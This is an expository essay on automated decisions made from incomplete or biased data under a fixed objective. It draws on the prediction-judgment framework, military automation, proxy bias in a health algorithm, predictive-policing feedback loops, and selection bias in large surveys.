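# Automated decisions on incomplete or biased data with a fixed objective

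## Data, prediction, judgment and action

An automated decision system takes in data, infers what is probably true, and acts on the result without waiting for a person's approval. Banks use such systems to block suspicious card payments, and mining companies use them to drive trucks. The task is harder when the owners have specified the goal exactly and authorized the system to act, but can give it only poor data about the current situation. The data may be incomplete, lacking relevant cases, facts or recent changes. They may also be biased, with errors that lean in one direction, so collecting more of the same data does not cancel them out. The objective is fixed, meaning that people set the goal and the payoffs beforehand and the system does not revise them while it acts.

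Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international security, proposed a scheme for military automation in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020). They distinguished automated decisions on incomplete or biased data with a fixed objective, which they called risky, from automation on good data and from arrangements in which a machine advises and a person decides. Their scheme uses a method for breaking decisions into parts that economists had developed with business in mind.

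### The four parts

Decision-making can be divided into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data are the record of what is going on. Prediction, in the statistical sense, means using available information to fill in missing information. It includes forecasting tomorrow's weather and also identifying things in the present, as when software labels a shape in a photograph as a truck. Judgment means deciding what each possible outcome is worth. Action carries out the choice, and its effects produce new data. Military writers call much the same cycle the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). In organisations the phases overlap and feed back into one another, so Goldfarb and Lindsay treat the division as a rule of thumb for telling the functions apart.

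*Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, published in The National Interest, illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment with a stock example, the decision to take an umbrella. A program with enough past weather records can put the chance of rain at, say, 40 per cent. Whether to take an umbrella also depends on how much the walker minds getting wet and how much she minds carrying it unnecessarily. Two people with the same forecast can sensibly make different choices. A better forecast would not settle their disagreement, since one of them may not mind rain even when it is certain.

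### What the model adds

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, put this into notation. A decision-maker chooses an action $x$ from a set $X$. Her payoff $u(x,\theta)$ depends on the action and on $\theta$, the state of the world, which she cannot observe directly: rain or no rain, fraud or no fraud. Before she chooses she receives a signal $s$, which is the prediction, and it turns her initial beliefs about the state, $F(\theta)$, into revised ones, $F(\theta \mid s)$. She then solves

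$$\max_{x \in X} \int u(x,\theta)\, dF(\theta \mid s)$$

In words, she averages each action's payoff over the possible states, weighting each state by its probability given the signal, and picks the action with the highest average. Textbook decision theory takes the payoff function $u$ as known, but in Agrawal and colleagues' model a person has to discover it for each pairing of an action with a state, which takes time and effort. They call this discovery judgment, a much narrower meaning than the everyday one.

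Credit-card fraud illustrates the difference between prediction and judgment. A bank must approve or refuse each transaction. If it knows for certain which transactions are honest, it has little need to think about payoffs, because it can approve the honest ones and refuse the rest. If it is unsure, it also has to know how bad it would be to turn away an honest customer or to pay a thief.

Suppose that approving an honest payment earns the bank 2, refusing one costs it 8 in lost goodwill, approving a fraud costs 90, and refusing a fraud costs nothing. If $p$ is the probability of fraud, approval is worth $2(1-p) - 90p$ and refusal is worth $-8(1-p)$, so approval is better when $p$ is below 10 per cent. The prediction supplies $p$, while the threshold depends on the bank's judgment of what each outcome is worth. If the bank decides that refusing an honest payment costs it 3 instead of 8, the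 threshold drops to about 5 per cent, even though the data are the same.

The simplest version of the model also brings out how little a prediction is worth without any judgment. It has two states, with probabilities $\mu$ and $1-\mu$, a safe action that always pays $S$, and a risky action that pays either $R$ or $r$, where $R > S > r$. The decision-maker has not yet worked out in which states the risky action pays well. For each state she gives it a chance $v$. The risky action is then worth

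$$\mu[vR + (1-v)r] + (1-\mu)[vR + (1-v)r] = vR + (1-v)r$$

and $\mu$ has dropped out. Even a perfect forecast of the state would leave her choice where it was. Someone who has done the judging but has no forecast is better off, though she may still have to gamble: if she knows that the risky action pays in the first state alone, she takes it when $\mu R + (1-\mu)r$ exceeds $S$. With both a perfect forecast and the payoffs in hand she takes the risky action exactly when it pays. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that prediction and judgment are complements, each raising the value of the other, as long as judgment is not too difficult.

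Agrawal and colleagues state openly that it is an assumption of the model that only people can exercise judgment. They defended it by arguing that, outside rudimentary experiments in closed environments, no AI could then work out a utility function that exists in people's heads. However, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accepted in *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* that people will recast some judgment tasks as a series of predictions.

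### When payoffs can be written down in advance

A machine can make a decision alone if people have made the necessary judgments beforehand. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, reduces this requirement to a rule of the form "if X then Y". People must be able to specify the rule completely and have plenty of data for telling X from not-X. Video games meet both conditions because they have points to maximise and millions of earlier games to learn from. A ride-sharing company meets them for routes and billing, but leaves the driver to look after passengers' safety and handle crowded streets.

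The number of payoffs to specify depends on the number of possible actions and states. In a radiology example from Agrawal and colleagues, software reports that a mass in a patient's liver has a 66.6 per cent chance of being benign, a 33.3 per cent chance of being malignant and a 0.1 per cent chance of not being real. If the options are a biopsy or nothing, somebody has to value six combinations, which is feasible for one scan. Goldfarb and Lindsay point to diabetes, depression and hypertension as conditions where treatment varies so much between patients that nobody could settle the payoffs in advance, so a doctor has to look at the prediction and judge each case. Where a diagnosis leads straight to a treatment, the software's developer could set the payoffs once for all patients. That one judgment then applies to a very large number of cases, which gives organisations a reason to concentrate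 decisions at the top.

### The four-way table

Goldfarb and Lindsay's table crosses the difficulty of the judgment with the supply of data, and attaches a military example to each combination.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment is defined | Automation advantage, as in logistics and administration | Automation risk, as in errors of targeting |
| Judgment is difficult | Human-machine teaming, as in intelligence and planning | Human advantage, as in strategy and command |

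Logistics and administration suit machines because peacetime bureaucracy has already structured the work. In strategy and command, by contrast, information is scarce and people dispute the aims, so Goldfarb and Lindsay give humans the advantage. Intelligence work is hard to automate despite its many reports and sensor feeds, because the notes on where each item came from are missing or misleading, and a change of mission can make all the data irrelevant. A machine can help sort the material, but people have to guide and audit the machine and make the decision.

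The remaining combination is sparse data with a defined objective. Goldfarb and Lindsay's example is an autonomous weapon that mistakes noncombatants or its own side for a target and fires on them. The instruction may be faultless, but the error came earlier, when the weapon predicted what the object was. In the bank example, the 10 per cent threshold is right, but the software puts a payment's chance of being fraudulent at 1 per cent when it is really 20 per cent, and so makes the payment. This can fairly be called premature automation, because the machine is given a clear goal and authority to act before the data can support its predictions.

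The Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for an automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles, fits the description closely, although it predates modern machine learning. It had a very clear goal. Lindsay recounts the objections of David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from the project's panel on computing. Parnas argued in 1985 that programmers would have to build in assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys that nobody could verify before the battle, and that the enemy could invalidate when it attacked. Military programmers normally fix such errors in the field, and the US Navy flew them to ships by helicopter to do so, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. The project never became an operational system, so Parnas's engineering argument was never tested against a real failure.

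Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, an article in *International Security*, extended the reasoning from the economics of business decisions to war. They argued that cheaper prediction makes good data and clear judgment more valuable, and that war may supply little of either. The table, too, rests on reasoning and illustrations; they did not measure how often machines or people go wrong in any of its corners. In their popular account of the study, they drew out two consequences. Armed forces that rely on AI will become more complex, because they will have to maintain their data and keep their machines in line with their aims. Enemies will have more reason to attack the data and confuse the aims. An enemy who successfully attacks the data can move a task from the table's plentiful-data column to its sparse-data column while the machine's orders stay the same.

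### Where the lines blur

Both axes are matters of degree. Lindsay ties the prospects of automation to how far institutions have standardised a task. He doubts that "military AI" is a coherent category and prefers to consider one task at a time. Georgia Tech's release on the 2022 article highlights its example of driverless trucks run by the mining company Rio Tinto. The trucks have abundant, predictable data about routes and traffic, and they need little human help until a road is closed or blocked. During a closure, a truck's goal stays the same but its data no longer describe the road, so the task temporarily becomes risky to automate.

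The label "sparse" is also too narrow, because Goldfarb and Lindsay include unreliable, skewed and manipulated data along with missing data. Even ten million daytime photographs of vehicles belong in the right-hand column if the system has to work at night.

The axes are also less independent than the layout suggests, because poor data call for more judgment. The bank that could identify every fraud needed to know only that it prefers honest payments to fraudulent ones, while the uncertain bank had to decide how bad each kind of mistake would be. An objective can therefore be complete enough for good data but not for bad data. "Destroy enemy vehicles" is a sufficient order if recognition is perfect. If one identification in five is wrong, somebody has to decide how bad it would be to hit a bus, and the people who wrote the order may never have considered that.

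The framework also reflects the AI of its time. Agrawal and colleagues built their model on the claim that recent advances in AI were all advances in prediction, and they had in mind systems that turn one kind of input into one kind of output. In 2023, Lindsay classed programs that generate text and images as another sort of statistical prediction and dismissed artificial general intelligence as "science fiction". Systems that plan and carry out long tasks are harder to fit into the framework, because they choose among intermediate steps whose payoffs nobody specified in advance. The framework is therefore an unreliable guide to what only humans can do. Its four parts still help locate a mistake, since an investigator can ask whether the record, the inference, the payoffs or the execution was at fault.

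### Judgment and interpretation

If the people who set a fixed objective did their work properly, they have already decided what every outcome is worth. Bringing a person back into an automated decision based on incomplete or biased data therefore cannot help by supplying values. She would have to interpret the data by working out what they mean in the particular case, including what they leave out.

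Goldfarb and Lindsay do not keep prediction and judgment apart. They describe AI as taking over "the interpretation of information, or what we have described as prediction", which assigns interpretation to the machine. Later in the same paper, however, part of their case for human judgment is that soldiers at the front should assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable. Lindsay acknowledges a broader sense of judgment that includes "all manner of meaning, value, preference, or care". In that sense people have judgment to add almost everywhere, more or less by definition, but in the narrow sense that the mathematics requires, they have none to add once the payoffs are fixed.

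Suppose a drone watches a road in a district for which the army has few records, and its software classifies a line of trucks as a military convoy. An officer looks at the same images and disagrees. She may know that it is market day in the next village, a fact the software lacked but that a calendar of market days might have supplied. If she has only the images and the same thin records, her presence helps only if she reads weak evidence better than the software does, and nothing in the table establishes that people do. "Automation risk" marks a machine with bad data as worse than a machine with good data. It does not compare a machine and a person who both have bad data, which is the comparison that matters to the officer's commander. Goldfarb and Lindsay do credit people with an advantage when data are sparse, but only where the aims are also hard to settle, and there the advantage might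 come entirely from the values people contribute.

Either the officer or the software may read the images more accurately. If neither reads them well enough to justify firing, handing over the decision only changes whether the officer or the software makes the mistake, and the commander would do better to wait or send someone to look.

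## How data fall short, and what each defect does to a prediction

Sending someone to check helps only if more observation can correct the defect in the data. Sometimes a system has too few cases, and its predictions scatter around the true value until more cases come in. Often, though, the records are skewed in one direction because of who is missing from them or what the record keepers chose to measure.

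### Random and systematic error

Statisticians separate the two kinds of error with a formula for mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. Write $\theta$ for the quantity a bank wants to know, say the share of its payments that are fraudulent, and $\hat\theta$ for the estimate it gets from a sample. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta]-\theta\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)}_{\text{variance}}$$

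If the bank drew many samples and made an estimate from each, bias would be the difference between the average estimate and the true value. Variance would measure how widely the estimates spread around that average.

Suppose 10 per cent of payments are fraudulent, but customers notice and report only seven frauds in ten, so the bank's files list the other three as honest. A random sample from the files will give an estimated fraud rate of about 7 per cent. The bias is 3 percentage points however many files the bank reads, while the variance, $0.07 \times 0.93 / n$ for a sample of $n$ payments, shrinks as $n$ grows. The typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 3.9 points with 100 payments, 3.01 with 10,000 and 3.00 with a million.

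Having too few cases mainly increases the variance of a prediction. If the bank has handled 20 payments to a new kind of shop and one was a fraud, its estimate is 5 per cent, but one fraud more or less would have made it 10 per cent or zero. More payments to such shops will fix this, but more payments to supermarkets will help only if fraud works the same way in both places.

More facts about each case can also help. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* compared forecasts of medical costs for 2.6 million people on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A standard model accounted for 2 to 5 per cent of the variation in costs. The best model, which used a more flexible method and added histories of risk and local social conditions, accounted for 27 to 41 per cent. The standard model underestimated costs for Black patients and overestimated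 them for White patients, with differences of \$11 to \$46 per person per month. The best model narrowed the differences to between \$5 and \$25.

### Records missing for a reason

Suppose a bank has 1,000 suspicious payments on file. It has established what happened in 600 of them, and 180 of those were frauds. Nobody finished investigating the other 400. The economist Charles Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, treats missing outcomes of this kind by asking first what the data imply without any assumption about the unseen cases. Write $Y=1$ for a fraud and $Z=1$ for a payment whose outcome the bank knows. The true rate is

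$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1\mid Z=1)\,P(Z=1) + P(Y=1\mid Z=0)\,P(Z=0)$$

The bank knows every term on the right except $P(Y=1\mid Z=0)$, the fraud rate among the unresolved payments, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If none of the 400 unresolved payments was a fraud, the overall rate is 180 out of 1,000, or 18 per cent. If all of them were, it is 580 out of 1,000, or 58 per cent. The interval is 40 points wide because 40 per cent of the outcomes are missing. *Partial Identification* applies the same reasoning to houses that never go up for sale, where the interval is as wide as the share of such houses.

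A file of a million payments with the same proportions would give the same interval. *Partial identification and missing data* (2017) defines identification as what arbitrarily large samples could in principle reveal, so it does not depend on sample size. To get a single number, the bank has to assume something about the unresolved payments. The usual assumption is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that frauds are as common among the 400 unresolved payments as among the 600 resolved ones. The rate is then 180 out of 600, or 30 per cent. A weaker assumption, that frauds are no more common among the unresolved payments than among the resolved ones, narrows the interval to between 18 and 30 per cent.

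In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. Missing at random is a strong assumption here, because investigators may have dropped cases that looked harmless or cases where the thief had hidden the evidence.

The interval is sometimes enough to act on. In the earlier example, the bank did better to refuse payments with more than a 10 per cent chance of fraud. Even the lower end of the interval, 18 per cent, is above that threshold, so if the bank can't tell these payments apart, it should refuse them all. If only 30 of the 600 had been frauds, the interval would have run from 3 to 43 per cent. Assuming the data were missing at random, the bank would then estimate a rate of 5 per cent and approve the payments. That decision would depend on the assumption,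 because the records are also compatible with a rate four times the threshold.

Inputs, like outcomes, can be missing for a reason. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examined a risk model that used family history of disease, which the records under-reported more for Black patients. A model without race as an input gives a blank family history the same weight for everybody. A blank is weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient, so the model underestimated Black patients' risk. Adding race as an input raised the Black share of patients in the upper half of predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. The improvement came from information about whose records were likely to have gaps, and more records with the same gaps would not have supplied it.

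### A bad proxy

A hospital's files show what a patient's care cost but not how much care the patient needs, so cost becomes a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next year. At the hospital studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically eligible for the extra help. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

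Outsiders rarely get to examine such a program closely, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost \$5,147 and White patients \$4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

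The cause was a difference in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost \$1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, competing demands from jobs and child care, distrust, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the mix of causes, a model that predicted cost accurately would understate Black patients' needs.

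The study's most quoted figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. Their experiments with new models are closer to what a developer could do. They trained three models on the same inputs and changed only the label, the outcome that a model learns to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was only modestly worse at predicting cost. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent under the cost model.

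Doctors' discretion made little difference to the share of Black patients enrolled. It was 19.2 per cent, against 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues credit the doctors with correcting a small part of the bias, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

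Later work supports the diagnosis. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) revisited the case with two models that differed only in their label. Switching the label from cost to health changed the measured gap by 0.47 conditions, in a population that averaged 1.35, and no subgroup then had an error above a quarter of a condition. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that ordinary validity checks would have accepted cost as a measure, because it reliably records how much care people use. A small sample that includes the right outcome can expose the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that identified the least biased of the three labels from 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the available data.

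A bad proxy can even make additional information harmful. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, explain this with two people who have identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. A model that uses neighbourhood to predict arrests will still rate him the greater risk, because he is more likely to be arrested again even though he is probably less likely to offend.

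In general, an input makes predictions of the true outcome worse if, after allowing for the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, more inputs generally help, as people usually assume. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested this on a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and one with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographic details. The model with fewer inputs found more of the high-need patients at every programme size.

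Counting diagnosed illnesses does not completely solve this problem, because a diagnosis also depends on access to a doctor. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) cites an estimate that 29 per cent of American diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16 per cent of those with insurance. A model that learns from diagnoses will underestimate diabetes in both groups, and by more among the uninsured.

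### Stale records, shifted conditions and manipulation

A stale record was accurate when it was made. Suppose fraud has risen from 2 to 6 per cent of payments, and a bank pools 90,000 old payments with 10,000 recent ones. It will estimate a fraud rate of 2.4 per cent. If it uses only the recent payments, the estimate will be about 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of only a quarter of a percentage point, so the smaller dataset gives a much better prediction. The choice is harder when the bank has just 50 recent payments, because sampling error alone is then about 3.4 points, nearly as bad as the 4-point bias from relying on the old rate.

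Staleness is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it is now used on. Shift can also occur between places or populations. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* gives the example of SCORE2, a European tool that predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers divided Europe into four regions and calibrated the tool to the average risk in each. Dutch analyses found that it performed worse for people of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin. An older score from the Framingham Heart Study in the United States predicted well for White people of European descent but overestimated the average risk in some other groups.

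When only the mix of cases has changed, the developer can still use old data by giving more weight to the old cases that resemble the new ones. If the same facts now lead to different outcomes, the developer needs new outcome data, which may take ten years to collect for a tool that predicts ten-year risk.

People who deliberately manipulate data choose the direction of the error. Boston College's *Machine learning systems need informed (i.e., human) oversight* (2021), a summary of research by Mike Teodorescu, Gerald Kane and colleagues, mentions social-media users who could steer a content filter by flooding the platform with their own views. Collecting more posts would not help, since the same users could supply those too. The platform would need evidence that they do not control. Manipulators can also change tactics once the platform corrects for the old ones, so the error measured last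 month may not reliably predict next month's.

### Selective labels and feedback

A lender learns whether an applicant would have repaid only if it grants the loan, and a court learns how a defendant behaves on bail only if a judge releases him. This is the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases where an earlier decision revealed them. Once a system makes those decisions, its predictions determine what data it will be trained on next. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (2026), James O'Sullivan argues that welfare agencies train fraud models on a skewed record when they use past enforcement data, because officials had watched poorer people and minorities more closely.

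*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how far such a loop can go. Predictive policing uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In the model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, goes to that colour's area, and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour. The mix of colours is the system's running estimate of where crime happens.

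If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the system never learns that the areas are alike. If the rates differ, suppose that a visit to A uncovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ and a visit to B with probability $\lambda_B$. When B has a share $x$ of the balls, its share of newly added balls is, on average,

$$\frac{x\,\lambda_B}{x\,\lambda_B + (1-x)\,\lambda_A}$$

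If the crime rate is 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get 52.4 per cent of the patrols in proportion to crime. But when B has 60 per cent of the records, it receives 62.3 per cent of the new ones, and when it has 90 per cent, it receives 90.8 per cent. B's share of new records always exceeds its current share, so in the long run the officer goes only to B.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in two districts of Oakland, California. Patrols allocated in proportion to crime would have gone to the district with more crime 56.7 per cent of the time, but the model converged on sending all of them there. Gradually discarding old records did not prevent this.

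Crime reports from residents weaken the effect because they do not depend on where the police went. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, the urn formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, which is a small error. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, it seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.

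Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding crimes that police discover in an area in proportion to the time they spend there. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in one area and 10 per cent in another, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in the first and 10 per cent of those in the second. In the simulations, this brought patrols back to roughly the right proportions. The correction assumes that police who visit an area find crime at its true rate and that residents report it at that rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed, and warn that the correction might fail without this assumption.

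### When selective data reverse a bias

It is tempting to conclude that a model trained on prejudiced decisions will repeat the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, showed that it can do the opposite. In their model, police officers decide whether to search pedestrians for contraband. They see the facts that will go into the record, $X$, and also things that nobody records, $U$, such as nervous behaviour. They search when

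$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, U, R] \geq c - \tau R$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the person carries contraband, $c$ is the cost of a search, and $R$ is 1 for Black people and 0 for White people. The term $\tau$ measures the officers' prejudice. The larger it is, the less suspicion they need before searching a Black pedestrian.

Suppose two groups look identical in the records. In each group, half the people behave nervously, and 20 per cent of the nervous people and 4 per cent of the calm people carry contraband, so the overall rate is 12 per cent. Officers search members of the favoured group only if the chance of finding contraband exceeds 10 per cent, so they search only the nervous half. For the other group the threshold is 3 per cent, so they search everyone. A developer can train a model on the resulting data in several ways.

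| What the model predicts | Favoured group | Group facing prejudice | Effect on the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband, among people searched | 20% | 12% | Reversed |
| A search, among everyone | 50% | 100% | Copied |
| Contraband found, counting unsearched people as carrying none | 10% | 12% | Copied |

A model trained only on people the police searched rates the favoured group as more dangerous than the other group, because its data contain none of the favoured group's calm members, who are mostly innocent. The other group's data are more representative because the officers were prejudiced against it. An automated system that searched everyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent would then search only members of the favoured group.

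The reversal depends on officers using information that is missing from the data, and on their prejudice affecting whom they search but not what they record. It would no longer follow if they planted evidence on Black pedestrians or ignored it on White ones. The developer must also train the model on actual outcomes among the people searched. A model that is trained to predict the officers' decisions, or that counts every unsearched person as innocent, reproduces the prejudice. Ensign's urn makes a similar mistake to counting unsearched people as innocent, because it treats an area as free of crime when no patrol was there to discover any. An auditor who knows only that past decisions were prejudiced therefore cannot tell which way a model will err.

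The same reasoning applies where prejudice produces fewer records. A manager prejudiced against Black applicants hires only those who seem exceptionally good, so the Black employees in the company's files perform well, and a model trained on their performance favours Black applicants. The more prejudiced the manager, the more the model overestimates them. If the developer leaves race out of the inputs and the other inputs don't reveal it, the gap between the groups can move either way.

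Rambachan and Roth illustrated their result with records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which covered more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They created datasets with different degrees of prejudice by treating some real searches as if they had never happened, and they hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the prejudice increased, the model trained on search outcomes placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. The exercise uses only people whom officers searched, so it cannot show what officers would have found on everyone else. The theoretical result describes a model with unlimited data, so a larger sample would not remove the reversal or the copying.

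## Why decision-makers think they have enough data

Decision-makers often know the number of records in their database better than any other figure about it, but that number doesn't show whether the data is incomplete or biased. A large number can still reassure them, as can a good test score, a confidently written answer, or a similar system that works well elsewhere. They may also have a budget or a contract that depends on the data being good enough.

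### Counting records instead of coverage

Suppose a pollster has answers from 2.3 million American voters, about 1 per cent of the electorate. The usual formula gives a margin of error below a tenth of a percentage point, but it assumes a random sample, and these voters chose whether to answer. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) derives an exact expression for the error in such cases.

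Let $Y$ be 1 for every voter who supports a certain candidate and 0 for the rest, and let $R$ be 1 for every voter whose answer the pollster has. The pollster has $n$ answers from a population of $N$, a share $f = n/N$. The average among the recorded voters differs from the true average by

$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\frac{\mathbb{E}[RY]}{\mathbb{E}[R]}-\mathbb{E}[Y]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives

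$$\bar Y_n-\bar Y_N=\rho_{R,Y}\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_Y$$

The first term, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, measures how strongly being in the file correlates with the answer a person gives. The middle term depends on the unobserved share of the population, and $\sigma_Y$ is the spread of the quantity. The identity holds however the records were collected, provided each recorded answer is true.

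Random sampling keeps the correlation near zero, at around $1/\sqrt{N}$. Nothing does so when people select themselves. From a large survey before the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump, which looks negligible. But an error of that kind is as large as the typical error of a random sample of size

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

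With $f = 0.01$ and $\rho = -0.005$, this comes to about 400. An estimate from the 2.3 million answers would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, roughly forty times the stated margin. Even an estimate from half the electorate, 115 million people, would be only as accurate as one from a random sample of 40,000 if the correlation stayed the same.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given in the American vaccination campaign of 2021, so survey estimates of uptake could be checked directly. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC count. One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, and another, by the Census Bureau, had about 75,000 responses per round. By May, these two surveys overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 and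 14 percentage points respectively. The third, an Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people, was 4.2 points out, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Ipsos recruited its panel by post and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. The Facebook survey under-represented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and its weights did not correct for education. The missing education weights can't fully explain the error, since the Census Bureau weighted by education and race and was still off by 14 points. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found a similar result in India, where an international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses,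 estimated vaccination less accurately than a designed survey of 2,700.

The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), agreed in *Big data, big problems* that it overestimated vaccination, but reasonably replied that they had built it to detect changes and compare places. In their simulations, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately as the survey did on one of its worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 a week by the summer. An official who used the survey in May to send help to the least vaccinated states would have done fairly well, but a system programmed to lift restrictions at 70 per cent uptake would have lifted them too early. The survey was less dependable for measuring the pace of vaccination, because its error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May.

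### Carrying over success from commerce

Banks, retailers and advertisers have automated many predictions, so it is natural to expect the same elsewhere. *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) lists eight conditions that favour machine learning. Lindsay applied them to war and found most hard to meet.

| Condition for machine learning | Lindsay's assessment of war |
|---|---|
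| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Rarely true, because hundreds of factors interact |
| Large digital sets of matched inputs and outputs exist, or people can create them | Exercises supply some, but each war has unique features |
| Feedback is clear, with definable goals and measures | Goals are ambiguous and contested, and they change |
| The task needs no long reasoning from background knowledge or common sense | Most command decisions depend on both |
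| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may examine them |
| Users can tolerate some error | Often true, but less so for nuclear operations or hostage rescue |
| The thing to be learned does not change rapidly | Both sides keep changing weapons and methods |
| The task needs no special dexterity or mobility | War is physically demanding, and equipment breaks down |

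Lindsay attributes good data to institutions. A bank can learn from card payments because shops record them in a common format and customers have a procedure for disputing charges, which helps the bank identify fraud. Companies also agree on technical standards, access and maintenance, and courts enforce their contracts. Enemies share few such arrangements, and each gains by deceiving the other. Lindsay adds that the outbreak of a war is evidence of bad information, because at least one side has probably misjudged the balance of power or interests. If the two sides had agreed about that balance, they would have preferred a settlement to the losses of fighting.

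The war in Ukraine offers some support for this. The National Interest essay pointed out that the AI already helping Ukraine early in the war was in civilian institutions away from the battlefield, for example in commercial logistics and in Microsoft's defences against destructive software. But nearly everyone had overestimated Russia using the best data available, and the essay attributed Russia's own intelligence failures more to its leaders' insularity than to poor data.

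Lindsay bases this contrast on the nature of war and does not measure how military systems perform. He accepts that geography, shared infrastructure and customary limits make some military problems stable enough to automate. Systems can also learn despite rapid change. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell observe that spam filters keep up with spammers partly because new emails arrive faster than spam changes. A military system could keep up in the same way if people can confirm within hours what its targets were, but it lacks this advantage if confirmation takes months or never comes.

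The list also dates from 2017, when Brynjolfsson and Mitchell presented it as a guide to the methods then dominant. Language models have since made its criterion about long chains of reasoning much less reliable. They have affected the criterion about unstable conditions less, because a model still needs information about what changed.

### Testing on data from the same source

Developers normally train a model on part of their data and test it on the rest. A good test score can make the data seem adequate even when they aren't, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data and share their defects. A model trained on the files of the bank that misses three frauds in ten will predict a fraud rate of 7 per cent instead of the true 10 per cent, but it will seem accurate when the bank tests it on its other files.

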